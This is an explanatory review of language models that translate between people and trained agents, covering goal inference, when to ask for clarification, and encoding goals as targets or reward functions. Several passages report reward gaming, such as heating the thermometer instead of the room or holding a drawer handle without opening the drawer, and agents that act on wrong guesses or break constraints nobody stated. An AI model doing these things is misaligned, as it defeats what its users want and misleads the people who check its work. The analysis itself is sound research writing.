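# Language models as translators between people and trained agents: inferring goals, designing situations and reporting back

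## A language model between a person and an agent without language

A language model is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that can read a request and write an answer. Many other learned systems can do neither. The controller that keeps a walking robot upright turns sensor readings into motor commands. AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's proof-search program, works only on statements in a formal language. A person who wants something from such a system, or wants to know what it has done, needs a translator, and since about 2022 researchers have used language models as translators. Meta's program Cicero, a well-known example, plays the board game Diplomacy by combining a language model with a planner that picks the moves.

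The language model here translates between a person and a trained agent, which is a system that has learned to choose actions in some environment but does not converse with people.

### What a trained agent is

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error. At any moment the agent is in a state, which is everything about its situation that affects what happens next. It picks an action from its action space, the set of all actions it can take. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. In *The RL/LLM Taxonomy Tree*, Pternea, Singh and colleagues (2024) write one step as (s, a, r, s′), for state, action, reward and next state.

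The reward comes from a reward function, a rule that scores states or actions. Training adjusts the agent to increase its total reward, usually counting later rewards somewhat less than earlier ones. The result is a policy, the agent's learned rule for choosing an action in each state. The policy can be a table with one row per state if the problem is small, but for large problems it is normally a neural network. None of this requires language. The policy can also run without the reward function after training, so the agent may contain no explicit record of its goal.

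A heater controller makes a convenient running example. Its state is a single temperature reading T, in degrees Celsius, and its action is a heating power in kilowatts. The policy it has learned is

power = 0.5 × (20 − T), with a floor of 0 and a ceiling of 2.

The controller sets 0.5 kW at a reading of 19 degrees and 1.5 kW at 17. It runs at the full 2 kW at 16 and below, and is off at 20 and above. A reward function that penalizes distance from 20 degrees and electricity use could have produced a rule like this. Because the power reaches zero at 20, a room that loses heat through its walls will settle a little below 20.

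The controller takes a number and returns a number. It cannot accept "I'm cold" as input or explain why the power dropped at noon. Even the 20 is an unlabeled constant in a formula, and someone has to work out from the formula that it acts as a target.

### Three translations

To connect a person with such an agent, the translator has to carry out three different functions, with the agent's own run between the second and the third:

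- Goal inference: (prompt, context) → goal
- Encoding: (goal, facts about the agent) → something the agent responds to
- The agent's run: (that input, environment) → record of states and actions
- Reporting: (record, goal, the person's question) → report in words

Suppose someone types "Could you make it 22 in here?" The goal is a room at 22 degrees. The controller has no input for a target, but it responds to a temperature reading, so the translator can send it T − 2 instead of the true reading T. The controller's rule then becomes 0.5 × (20 − (T − 2)), or 0.5 × (22 − T). In a room at 19 degrees, the controller receives 17 and sets the heater to 1.5 kW instead of 0.5 kW. The translator can then report that the room is at 19 degrees and that the heater is running at 1.5 kW to warm it towards 22. For other agents, the translator might encode the goal as a target state, a new reward function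 or a change in the agent's surroundings.

A translation is faithful if it keeps the meaning of its source, however well or badly it reads. "The room will be at 22 by six o'clock" reads well, but nothing in the controller's rule supports it. The controller's log shows a reading of 17, so a report copied straight from the log would give the wrong temperature for the room.

Real systems have the same difficulty with records. Lima, Vinci and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI for Robot Control*, put OpenAI's o3 model in charge of a fixed set of robot skills, such as navigating, picking up and placing. Each skill returns a short status text reporting success, failure, or a reason such as an unreachable pose. The researchers consider these texts critical for truthful accounts of failure, because without them the model may invent a plausible but wrong cause.

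### Where the arrangement sits among its neighbours

Pternea and colleagues reviewed 24 studies, published up to the end of 2023, that combine language models with reinforcement learning, and sorted them into three classes by which system helps which. In RL4LLM, reinforcement learning improves a language model. In LLM4RL, a language model helps train an agent for a task that has little to do with language. It may design the reward function, set goals, or supply or assist the policy. In RL+LLM, neither system trains the other, and the language model plans over skills the agent already has.

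A translator of this kind belongs mostly in the survey's RL+LLM category, but it falls under LLM4RL when it writes a reward function that the agent then trains on. Within RL+LLM, the survey distinguishes systems where the model makes one plan and has no further role from those where it receives the results in words. SayCan, which Google researchers released in 2022, is in the second group. For each of a robot's 551 skills, the language model estimates how likely the skill is to help with the request, and a learned function estimates how likely the robot is to succeed at it from its current state. SayCan multiplies the two estimates and runs the skill with the highest product.

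A 2023 scheme by Dasgupta and colleagues comes even closer to the three translations. It has a language model as planner, a trained agent as actor, and a reporter that observes what happened. However, the reporter is also a trained agent, and it sends the planner one of two possible messages. None of the survey's classes is defined by reporting to a person. Other surveys divide the field by role. According to *MIRA* (2026), Cao and colleagues distinguish information processors, reward designers, decision-makers and generators. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) has a similar list that includes planners and goal generators.

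A language model that chooses actions itself can make the trained agent unnecessary. Menchaca Resendiz and Klinger (2025), in *PARL*, tested this in October 2024 with GPT-4o, then a current OpenAI model. They described a small game and its current state in the prompt and asked the model for an action. Then they added the new state and the reward to the prompt and asked again, over 100 episodes. The model's weights never changed, so anything it learned came from the growing prompt. For comparison, they trained three conventional agents on about a thousand times as much experience.

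In Frozen Lake, where the player must cross a grid without falling into a hole, GPT-4o reached the goal in 66% of test episodes and the conventional agents in 61 to 67%. In Blackjack, GPT-4o won an average of 0.20 units per hand, against 0.04 for the best conventional agent. This is weak evidence of a difference, because each played only 100 hands and the gap is little more than one standard error. In Taxi, where the player must pick up and deliver a passenger, neither GPT-4o nor the conventional agents succeeded. The conventional agents learned to avoid penalties and lost 100 points per episode, while GPT-4o kept attempting illegal pick-ups and drop-offs and lost about 697.

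The game states still had to be translated after the agent was removed. Taxi encodes the car's position, the passenger's position and the destination as one integer, which GPT-4o could not decode reliably. Menchaca Resendiz and Klinger wrote a script for each game that turned the state into a sentence, and all the scores above depend on those scripts. In Frozen Lake, the average reward reached 1 after 32 episodes with the script, but only 0.55 by the end of training with raw states. GPT-4o is now an old model, so these results are better evidence about the set-up than about what language models can do.

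The other neighbouring approach is to train a policy end to end on instructions. Lee (2026), in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, dates the breakthrough to July 2023, when Google announced RT-2. Google's researchers took a language model that could also process images and trained it further on 130,000 robot demonstrations. The resulting model took in a sentence and a camera image and output numbers for the position and rotation of the robot's gripper. Roboticists call this a vision-language-action model. The prompt goes straight into the policy, which need not produce an explicit goal that someone could read and check. Because such a model typically outputs only movements, it can also serve as the trained agent in a larger system, with a conversational model between it and the person, as in several experiments from 2026.

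### Whether to keep the agent separate

Any current language model could do the arithmetic that controls the heater. The controller is still worth keeping because it can do this every second on a cheap chip, without a network connection, and always produces the same output for the same reading.

Speed matters more with robots. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, pauses for seconds at a time to work out its next movement. By contrast, *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Helix, a humanoid robot system whose motor policy runs at 200 cycles a second.

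Separate parts also make it easier to find what went wrong. *TiPToP* (2026) presents a robot system assembled from ready-made vision models and a planner. Its developers traced failures over 173 trials to particular modules and found that grasping was the main bottleneck. The system did as well as or better than a vision-language-action model in their comparison. Lima and colleagues point to a related safety benefit: their translator could only make valid calls to existing skills, so when ordered to fly to Paris, it refused and explained why. The translator was still not reliable, because after rightly refusing to do a somersault, it offered driving patterns that the robot could not perform either.

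The case against a separate agent became much stronger during 2026. Zhang and colleagues gave Astra direct control of a simulated two-armed robot on RoboDojo, a benchmark of 42 tabletop tasks. Astra chose every target for the grippers, and ordinary software without any learning turned the targets into joint movements. It succeeded in 22.48% of 2,100 trials, compared with 19.34% for the best of the 40 public robot policies on the leaderboard. GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, reached 0.88% through the same interface. The comparison with the policies is not perfectly even, because only the language models received written task descriptions.

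Astra's results varied widely by task, which the average doesn't show. It succeeded in 60% of attempts to push a T-shaped block into place, while no public policy exceeded 1%. Its success rate was 2% on building a tower, compared with 78.7% for the best policy, and 0% on inserting tubes, compared with 59.3%. When Zhang and colleagues moved to physical robots, they had to stop testing because Astra's actions damaged hardware.

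Shao (2026) reports in *OpenAI disbands its robotics team* that OpenAI moved its robotics researchers into its general research team in November. The company said this was because its general models, including Astra, can now be applied directly to robots. OpenAI is also under pressure to cut costs, so the decision is not purely technical.

*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) provides a more informative, direct comparison of ways to combine the two. The research team paired Astra with π0.5, a vision-language-action model that they had trained further on RoboDojo. Their prompts and tools differed from those of Zhang and colleagues, which may explain the lower figure for Astra alone.

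| Set-up on RoboDojo | Success | Astra tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | 6.91% | none |
| Astra sets subgoals, π0.5 carries them out | 5.83% | 0.39 |
| Astra alone | 15.56% | 2.56 |
| Astra reviews π0.5's proposed moves, four at a time | 25.83% | 2.80 |
| Astra reviews moves and has notes from demonstrations | 54.17% | 19.34 |

The second row shows the plain translator arrangement, in which the language model states a goal and the agent acts on it unsupervised. It did no better than the agent alone. One plausible reason is that such a system can only be as good as the skills the agent has learned, a limit Pternea and colleagues had already pointed out. π0.5 is weak on these tasks, and a better-chosen goal does not help an agent that cannot reach it. A stronger policy might have changed the result, but the team did not try one.

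Translating in the other direction, before anything moved, did help. The team's software converted the joint movements that π0.5 proposed into gripper positions, which Astra could accept, change or reject. The format also mattered for Astra's own commands. Its success rate fell from 15.56% to 9.72% when it had to give joint angles directly.

So there is still a case for a separate agent in late 2026, but it seems strongest for low-level motor control. In the same team's tests on physical robots, Astra completed 17 of 18 trials of picking up and placing rigid objects without any robot-specific training, but none of 11 attempts to insert a plug. On a humanoid, it set the direction while existing controllers did the walking. The Galbot Team's *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026) found a similar pattern. Astra beat the baseline methods on 13 of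 30 humanoid tasks when it used pretrained whole-body controllers, but it had trouble controlling a hand's finger contacts directly.

Cost and delay could fall, but at present Astra can take close to an hour per episode even on a benchmark it nearly solves. In interviews with Williams, Chong Zhang of ETH Zurich thought it entirely possible that one large model will both reason and act well, while Zeyu Shen of Princeton expected Astra to remain too slow to react to sudden changes. Williams adds that Astra is far too large to run on board a robot, so the robot would probably still need a small local model for when the connection drops.

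## Working out which goal a prompt expresses

Goal inference means working out, from a prompt and its context, what the person wants done. This is easier when the person names a temperature, as in "Could you make it 22 in here?", than when they say "It's cold in here", which may well be a request but isn't worded as one.

Goal recognition is a related task in which an observer works out what someone is trying to achieve by watching them act. Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, define such a problem by a description of how the world works, a starting state, a finite list of candidate goals and an ordered sequence of observed actions, which may have gaps. A translator can use both the prompt and the person's actions, since people often speak while doing something.

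### Literal content, goal and unsaid constraints

A person who asks "Could you make it 22 in here?" wants the room to be at 22 degrees, although the literal question is about ability and could be answered with "yes". They probably also have constraints they didn't mention, such as not running the heater while the window is open.

AI developers want their models to look past the literal words of a prompt. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, contrasts real helpfulness with "naive instruction-following". OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), a similar document, gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and loses every file on it. Deleting everything fits the words of the request but violates a constraint that the user would have thought too obvious to state.

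OpenAI wants the model to consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent, and to ask where appropriate. But in *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI also expects models acting as agents to fill in missing details themselves while keeping side effects under control. A translator therefore needs some way to decide whether to ask the user or fill in the details itself.

People also vary in how they express a goal. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, separate instructions, which name an action, from descriptions, which say what is good or bad. "Set the heater to 1 kW" is an instruction, and "I hate being below 21" is a description. In their simulations of a simple foraging game, instructions worked better when the listener acted only once or a few times, while descriptions worked better over longer runs because they still applied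 when the options changed. The description would therefore be more useful for a controller that runs all night.

### Goals as explanations of what someone said

Bayes' rule gives a standard way to combine these clues:

P(goal | utterance) ∝ P(utterance | goal) × P(goal)

The last term is the prior, the probability of the goal before the person spoke. The term before it is the likelihood, the probability that someone with that goal would say this. Multiplying the two for each goal, then dividing each product by the sum of the products, gives the posterior probabilities.

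Suppose someone near the heater says "It's cold in here". The numbers below are invented for illustration.

| Goal | Prior | Likelihood | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn the heat on | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.150 | 0.70 |
| Report the temperature | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.02 |
| No request, only a remark | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.060 | 0.28 |

Heat is now the most likely goal, although a mere remark started out twice as probable. Before turning the heater on, the translator should weigh the risk of a mistake against the interruption of asking. Suppose unwanted heating does 4 units of harm and the interruption does 1. Acting at once then has an expected harm of 0.30 × 4, or about 1.2, so the translator should ask if the answer would settle the matter. It should act without asking only if the probability of heat is above 0.75, or if the mistake would do less harm.

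Now suppose the person also gets up and closes the window. Say that someone who wants heat would do this with probability 0.6, and anyone else with probability 0.2. Multiplying these in raises the posterior for heat to 0.87 and lowers the expected cost of acting to about 0.5, so the translator can go ahead. (This assumes that the words and the action are independent once the goal is fixed.)

The arithmetic is easy, but good likelihoods are hard to come by. They have to reflect what the person could have said and didn't. Sumers and colleagues illustrate this with "I ate some of the cookies", which is literally true even if the speaker ate them all. A listener still infers that some are left, because a speaker who had eaten them all would have said so. The theory they build on, called Rational Speech Acts, describes this in three steps:

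- A literal listener keeps every state of the world in which the utterance is true.
- A speaker tends to choose the utterance that would be most useful to that literal listener.
- A pragmatic listener applies Bayes' rule to the speaker, asking which state would have led to this choice of words.

Any error in the method's assumptions about the speaker carries over to the goal it infers. If the person in the cold room always complains and never wants anything done, a likelihood of 0.5 for wanting heat will mislead the translator every time.

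### Language models as a source of likelihoods

Nobody can list every way of asking for a key, but a language model can assign a probability to any sentence. Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024) used this in an assistant called CLIPS, described in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*. CLIPS models the person as having a plan for both themselves and the assistant, carrying out their own part and sometimes saying some of the plan aloud.

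For each candidate goal, an ordinary planning program works out such a joint plan. CLIPS picks out the notable actions in the plan and forms possible commands from them, for example to hand over a particular key. The language model then estimates how likely a person with that command in mind would be to say the sentence that CLIPS received. The whole calculation is roughly

P(goal | words, actions) ∝ P(goal) × P(words | plan) × P(actions | plan)

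The language model supplies part of one factor and never names the goal, so it could be small and old. The team chose OpenAI models without chat tuning because their probabilities were more spread out. CLIPS also leaves its own actions out of the evidence. Otherwise, it might infer from its own inaction that the person's goal required no help.

The team tested CLIPS on 30 problems in a grid puzzle, where a player tries to reach one of four gems behind locked doors, and on 25 in a simulated household. In one puzzle problem, the player asks for a red key when three are available, and only the player's movements show which one would be useful. CLIPS gave the true goal an average probability of 0.74 in the puzzle, compared with 0.55 using words alone and 0.31 using actions alone. Random guessing would give 0.25, and 100 human raters averaged 0.67. In the household, the averages were 0.63 for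 the full method, 0.37 for words alone and 0.25 for actions alone.

GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images, scored only 0.29 when the researchers asked it for the goal directly. It dates from 2023 and saw a single frame with no worked examples, so its score is a poor guide to how a current model would do. The comparison of words, actions and both together is more informative because the rest of the method stayed the same. However, the researchers wrote the problems themselves, and the program has to enumerate every goal and plan, which is feasible for four gems but not for open-ended requests.

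CLIPS cannot ask clarifying questions, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues left to future work. When the goal is unclear, it chooses the action with the lowest expected cost over all the goals that are still possible. When a player asked for a red door and there were two, it opened the one that led to two gems.

### Preferences that outlast the request

Someone who says "I'd like the JetBlue flight" picks a flight and also reveals something about their preferences. In *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022) tried to recover those preferences as a reward function. They paired online workers for a flight-booking game. One player received a hidden set of weights on eight flight features, such as airline and price, and described the best of three flights to a partner. The partner had to learn to choose well in later rounds. The games produced 2,568 utterances.

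Their model assumes that a speaker's words do two jobs:

P(utterance | preferences) = α × P(words that pick out the best flight) + (1 − α) × P(words that describe the preferences)

They set α to 0.5 and trained networks built on BERT, an early language model, to estimate both parts. Then they tested whether the inferred preferences selected the right flight from new sets of three. The combined model was right 59.1% of the time, compared with 52.8% for a model that used only the chosen flight and 57.8% for one that used only the description. Random guessing would be right 33% of the time, and knowing three of the eight weights perfectly would give about 60%.

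Most of the benefit thus came from using the wording as evidence, and the chosen flight added just over one point. The flight choices contributed more as a game went on, because speakers kept mentioning the same few features while each new choice gave information about all eight. Every version's score may be too high, because the evaluation set consisted of the 91 games in which the human players had communicated best.

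For 20 of these reward functions, *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (2024) used a language model only to turn the players' messy descriptions into a list of the features that mattered. A separate learning method then estimated the weights, and it needed fewer examples than standard learning from human comparisons.

### Recognizing goals from actions alone

A translator sometimes has to infer a goal without any words, for example from what a person or another agent is already doing. Gusmão and colleagues tested four language models on this task without any training or examples. Each prompt contained the rules of a planning problem, the candidate goals (about 14 on average) and between 10% and 100% of the actions in a plan. The model scored every goal, and its answer counted as correct if no other goal scored higher than the true one.

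The comparison method relies on landmarks, which are actions that every plan for a given goal must include. It favours the goal with the largest share of its landmarks already observed, and it uses no language model.

| Method | Correct, 10% of actions seen | Correct, all actions seen | Goals returned at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks | 44.8% | 98.8% | 1.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67.3% | 96.9% | 4.9 |
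| GPT-5.4 | 47.3% | 78.5% | 4.6 |
| GPT-4o | 44.3% | 44.8% | 4.1 |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 3.0% | 24.5% | 0.1 |

GPT-OSS, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, named almost five goals at a time (last column), so it had more chances to include the right one. This explains much of its apparent lead over the landmark method when evidence is scarce. Of the goals it returned, 27.6% were correct, against 39.4% for the landmark method.

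GPT-4o's result is more worrying for a translator, because ten times as much evidence made no difference to its accuracy and its written explanations often contradicted its own scores. GPT-5.4 did use the evidence, but it still missed the goal about a fifth of the time when given the complete plan. One reason may be that it reasoned less, generating about 1,200 tokens per problem compared with roughly 7,000 to 11,000 for GPT-OSS. The prompt also required scores before any explanation, and the team did not test the reverse order.

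### What behaviour cannot settle

These puzzles assume that the agent pursues its goal competently. Without some such assumption, the same behaviour fits many goals. For example, Garry Kasparov won a game against the chess computer Deep Blue in 1997, presumably because he was trying to, but his moves are equally consistent with trying to lose and failing. If he had been playing a small child, that might have been the right explanation.

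The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong has argued that observation alone can never close this gap for an agent that may be irrational. The observer has to add what he calls normative assumptions, which act as priors in Bayesian terms. He proposes that language models can provide them, because human writing is full of such assumptions, such as that a champion playing for $700,000 wants to win and that a parent playing against a child may not. When Armstrong described both situations to GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, it gave a sensible answer to each.

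Critics replied that text seldom records people's true goals alongside what they did, and is often wrong when it does. One suggested using the model to predict likely behaviour from goals, then inverting the result to infer goals from behaviour. This is the Bayesian form again, and CLIPS does something similar with speech. Another pointed out that the sensible answers came from a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained on human feedback, while the original version gave various unhelpful ones. The model's assumptions therefore depend partly on whose feedback the developer used.

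The most serious dispute is over whether the words in a goal will keep referring to what people mean by them. Armstrong himself raised the worry that a model could write well about human flourishing and still mean something different by it. Some critics expected this problem to fade as models improved, since language carries so much information about the things it describes. But an agent that pursues a goal stated in words also gains if the words come to cover something easier to achieve. Keeping the agent separate from the translator, so that it cannot redefine the words, removes the most direct way of doing this, but the agent could still fool the translator. For example, an agent rewarded whenever the translator judges a room to be warm could heat the thermometer instead of the room.

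### When models ask and when they guess

Underspecified prompts are common. In *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026) used a language model to classify questions in several standard datasets, and the model marked between 16% and over half of them as underspecified. Recent measurements of how models respond to such prompts come mostly from chat, coding and office work. These settings involve no separate trained agent, but the model still has to decide whether to ask or guess.

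In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten models, none newer than GPT-4.1, a mixture of ambiguous and clear questions. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models flagged 60 to 80% of the ambiguous ones. When simply given the question, even the models most inclined to ask for clarification did so only about 5% of the time. The gap is smaller than these figures suggest, because many of the models also called a large share of the clear questions ambiguous.

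Newer models ask the user questions more often, but the rate varies widely between models. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), researchers tested three models on office tasks with details removed and gave them a tool for questioning the user. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. The first question typically came almost halfway through the work, when an agent may already have acted on a guess.

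The heater calculation implies that a translator should ask more readily when a mistake would do more harm. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to this with 2,208 prompts for routine software operations, such as deleting an old branch of code. The prompts varied in how clearly they stated the intention, how precisely they identified the target and how much damage an error could do. Agents asked more often when the target was vaguer, but higher stakes made little difference. The agents acted in 65.5% of low-stakes runs and 64.0% of high-stakes runs.

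Agents often guessed wrong when the target was vague. Among runs in which the agent acted, the share that did the right thing and nothing more fell from 67.9% with a named target to 8.6% with the vaguest one. Agents asked for clarification in 1.7% to 44.5% of runs, depending on the model and its harness, the software that gives a model its tools and runs it as an agent. One OpenAI model asked in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's own harness and 10.5% in another. Ji and colleagues suspect that an explicit tool for asking explains the difference. Such a tool would be easy to add to a translator.

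Unstated constraints seem to be the hardest gap in a prompt to notice. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote seven versions of each of 48 computer tasks, one complete and six with something vague or missing, and ran them 20,160 times in total across five models and four harnesses. A run succeeded only if the model finished the intended task and obeyed all its constraints, including any the prompt had left out.

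| Gap in the task information | Runs with a question | Success |
|---|---|---|
| None | not reported | 76.5% |
| Goal vague | 13.2% | 25.0% |
| Goal missing | 31.8% | 12.5% |
| Context vague | 11.7% | 27.8% |
| Context missing | 15.6% | 19.4% |
| Constraints vague | 5.8% | 33.7% |
| Constraints missing | 4.9% | 0.0% |

The zero in the last row is somewhat harsh, since agents were marked as failing for breaking rules they never saw. But they finished 77.5% of those tasks, so a user who looked only at the output would usually have found nothing wrong. Nobody answered the agents' questions in these runs. The team estimated that full answers would have raised success from 12.5% to 36.6% where the goal was missing, but only from zero to 3.2% where the constraints were missing, because the agents rarely asked about constraints.

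Asking more questions is not enough if they are unnecessary or vague. In *LHAW* (2026), a language model judged that GPT-5.2 asked for unnecessary clarification in 38% of the trials where it asked anything, while Gemini models asked for too little in 31%. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) found that prompting alone made models either ask about every query or ask vague questions. They trained a model with one reward for asking only when the query was ambiguous and another for questions whose answers made the correct response more likely.

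Training of this kind can work. The agent in *CLEAT* (2026) asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions, and judged correctly whether to ask for 83.95% of all instructions, vague or clear. However, a reward based on whether a query is ambiguous doesn't depend on how much harm a wrong guess would do, so it would not by itself correct the insensitivity to stakes that Ji and colleagues found.

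## Putting the goal into a form the agent can use

Once the translator has settled on a goal, it must encode it in a form the agent responds to. The heater controller needed only a subtraction, since sending T − 2 instead of T made it aim for 22 degrees, but most agents take more work. Researchers have mainly used four encodings, and the table shows how each might look for a more capable heating system.

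| Encoding | Heating example | What the agent must already be able to do | What is hard or impossible to express |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target state | "22 degrees" | Reach any reasonable state on demand | Activities with no end state, and how to get there |
| Reward function | Points for being near 22, minus a charge for electricity | Train or plan with a new reward, usually in a simulator | Qualities that nobody can write as a formula |
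| Existing skill | Run the "warm up" program | Carry out the skill reliably | Anything outside the list of skills |
| Point in the agent's internal representation | The vector that stands for a warm room | Represent the wanted behaviour, with a link to words or images | Behaviour missing from its training data |

The encodings also differ in how easily a person can check them before the agent acts. Anyone can read "22 degrees" and a programmer can read a reward function, but nobody can interpret a vector from inside a neural network without decoding it first.

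### Target states

A goal-conditioned policy takes a target state as an extra input and tries to reach it. It can be trained on millions of targets without anyone describing them in words, so the translator only has to turn the request into a target. This is trivial when the request is for a temperature, but a request for a headstand has to be turned into a position for every joint in a body.

*Bridging Environments and Language with Rendering Functions and Vision-Language Models* (Cachet, Dance and Sigaud, 2024) did this for a simulated humanoid with a cube beside it. Its vision-language model has two neural networks, one that turns an image into a vector (a list of numbers) and one that does the same for a text. Training on images and text from the internet has made the vectors of matching images and texts point in similar directions.

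A configuration q gives the positions and angles of the body and the cube, but not their velocities, so it contains only what a still picture can show. Graphics software renders q from m camera positions. The score for a text x is then

S(q, x) = (1/m) × Σₖ image(renderₖ(q)) · text(x)

where renderₖ(q) is the picture from camera k, and "image" and "text" are the two networks. All the vectors they produce have length 1, so each dot product is the cosine of the angle between picture and text. The score is the average over the cameras, of which the team used three: one in front and one 45 degrees to either side.

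A request becomes a movement in four steps:

1. Retrieve: the team generated 2.5 million varied poses in advance and stored their image vectors. Comparing a new text with all of them takes about 0.03 seconds and yields the 256 best matches.
2. Refine: the software adjusts each of these poses in small steps that raise its score. The real score is too slow and too jumpy for this, so a small network trained to imitate it supplies the direction of each step. A physics engine separates any body parts that end up overlapping. This takes 2.8 seconds.
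3. Select: the full vision-language model scores the refined poses from all three cameras and keeps the best. This step is optional and takes 21 seconds.
4. Reach: the goal-conditioned policy receives the winning pose as its target and controls the humanoid's joints to get there. Its reward in training was the distance to the target before each action minus the distance after it.

For comparison, the team trained multi-task agents that received the text vector directly. These agents had to learn both which pose a text meant and how to get into it. The team trained each agent on half of 256 tasks and tested it on the other half. The target-state method did better on 205 of the 256, although its policy had never trained on a task description.

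The same vision-language model selected the target poses and scored the humanoid's success. The result therefore shows that the humanoid reached poses the model scores highly, but not necessarily poses a person would recognize. Four other vision-language models also scored the refined poses above those that were retrieved but not refined, which gives some independent support for the targets, though not for the movements.

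The experiments with a single camera show how such a score can mislead. For "holding a blue box", the humanoid and the box looked close together from the front but far apart from the sides. In other poses, the body hid a misplaced leg, or the humanoid could not have held the pose without falling. Checking the chosen poses from the front again would have revealed none of these errors. Poses chosen using only the front camera scored an average of 0.626 from the front and 0.584 from the left. When three cameras were used, the averages were 0.615 and 0.610.

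Because the target is explicit, a developer can tell whether a failure came from a bad target or from a policy that couldn't reach it, and both kinds of failure occurred here. The refined targets scored higher on average than the best poses reached by agents trained separately on each task, but the goal-conditioned policy did not reach its targets accurately enough to beat those agents.

Cachet and colleagues left out tasks with no natural final pose, such as juggling and cycling. A target state also does not specify the route, so it cannot represent an instruction like "go to the door, but keep away from the stairs".

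More recent systems often use a picture as the target. *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) describes a common design in which a generative model produces an image or video of the goal and a lower-level policy works out the actions. In *GIFT* (2026), an image-editing model uses the robot's first camera image and the instruction to generate a picture of how the scene should look afterwards. *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) includes a robot model that accepts a goal image of either the final scene or an intermediate one. Both systems also pass the original instruction to the policy, which presumably helps with details a picture can't show, such as "slowly".

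In 2024, Cachet and colleagues argued against generated pictures because image models could not reliably match a particular environment and generating three views would have taken at least a minute. Image models have since improved, but a single generated view can still lead to the errors they found with one camera. One advantage of a picture is that the user can look at it before the robot moves.

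### Reward functions written by language models

A reward function can express things that a target state cannot, such as a walking speed, a trade-off between warmth and cost, or something to avoid along the way. But the agent has to train or plan again for each new reward.

Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023), in *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, had GPT-4 write rewards for a simulated four-legged robot and a simulated arm with a five-fingered hand. GPT-4 first filled in a template that described the motion in ordinary words. A second prompt then turned this description into code that set the numbers in a reward of the form

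R(s, a) = −Σᵢ wᵢ × n(rᵢ(s, a, ψᵢ))

Each rᵢ measures how far some quantity is from its target value ψᵢ, such as h − ψ for a body height h. The function n turns this difference into a penalty that is never negative, and the weight wᵢ determines how much the penalty counts. The agent was a planner that kept recalculating the best movements in a physics simulator, so a new reward took effect without any training.

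The system solved 90% of 17 tasks, compared with 50% when GPT-4 had to combine ready-made skills. Users could also watch and correct it. For example, getting the four-legged robot to stand up and moonwalk took four instructions.

The description step mattered because without it, GPT-4's reward for opening a drawer often scored only how far open the drawer was and left out moving the hand to the handle. Such a reward represents the goal correctly but doesn't guide the hand to the drawer when it is far away.

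Adding points for having the hand on the handle is the obvious repair, but it may lead the agent to earn its reward in the wrong way. Suppose (with invented numbers) that the agent gets 1 point for each second its hand is on the handle and 20 points for opening the drawer, which ends the task. Opening the drawer after holding the handle for 5 seconds earns 25 points, while holding the handle for a full minute earns 60, so an agent that maximizes this reward will leave the drawer shut. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, makes the general point that each term added to guide learning gives the policy something new to exploit. Rewarding only progress towards the handle, much as Cachet and colleagues did with distance to the target pose, would prevent this particular problem.

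The planner in Yu and colleagues' system similarly exploited its simulator. It produced fast, dexterous movements that real hardware could not perform, so the team had to add a term for steady motion before using a physical arm.

*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) removed the template and let GPT-4 write the whole reward program. Given the simulator's code and a task description, GPT-4 wrote 16 candidate programs. The system trained a policy on each one and measured how well the policy did the task. It then gave GPT-4 the best program, with a summary of how each reward term had changed during training, and asked for 16 improved versions. With five rounds in each of five restarts, this took up to 400 training runs per task.

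The resulting rewards matched or beat those written by human experts on 24 of 29 simulated tasks, even though the training settings had been tuned for the experts' rewards. Removing the summaries lowered the average score by 28.6% on the nine tasks where the team tested this.

However, the method needs a separate measure of success, which Ma and colleagues call a fitness function. The benchmarks came with one for every task, but a person who asks a translator for something new usually doesn't supply one. A fitness function can also leave out something people care about. In a task to make a humanoid run, the reward that scored best on the fitness function produced a fast runner. The team then replaced the automatic summaries with comments from a person. The new runner was a bit slower but steadier, and a large majority of 20 viewers preferred it.

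Reading the reward program is only a partial safeguard. Many of the successful programs correlated weakly with the experts' rewards, especially on harder tasks, and a few correlated negatively yet performed much better than the experts' rewards. Rejecting every reward that looked unlike an expert's would have ruled out some of the best ones. Watching the trained agent is a better check, but it is possible only after training, which takes a lot of computation.

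Some requests are hard to put into words, let alone a formula. Yu and colleagues give the example "walk gracefully" and suggest that users could show a video instead. Their system also could not change the reward partway through a task.

Current models should write better reward code than GPT-4, which is long out of date. The reward may still not capture what the person wanted, and some later work is about checking this. *RHyVE* (2026), for instance, treats rewards written by language models as hypotheses to verify before use.

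Retraining for every request has become less of an obstacle. *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025) presents a single policy for a simulated humanoid that accepts a reward, a target pose or a motion to copy, and acts on it with no further training. The policy was competitive with methods trained for specific tasks. A translator for such an agent could try several rewards quickly, but it would still have to find the right one.

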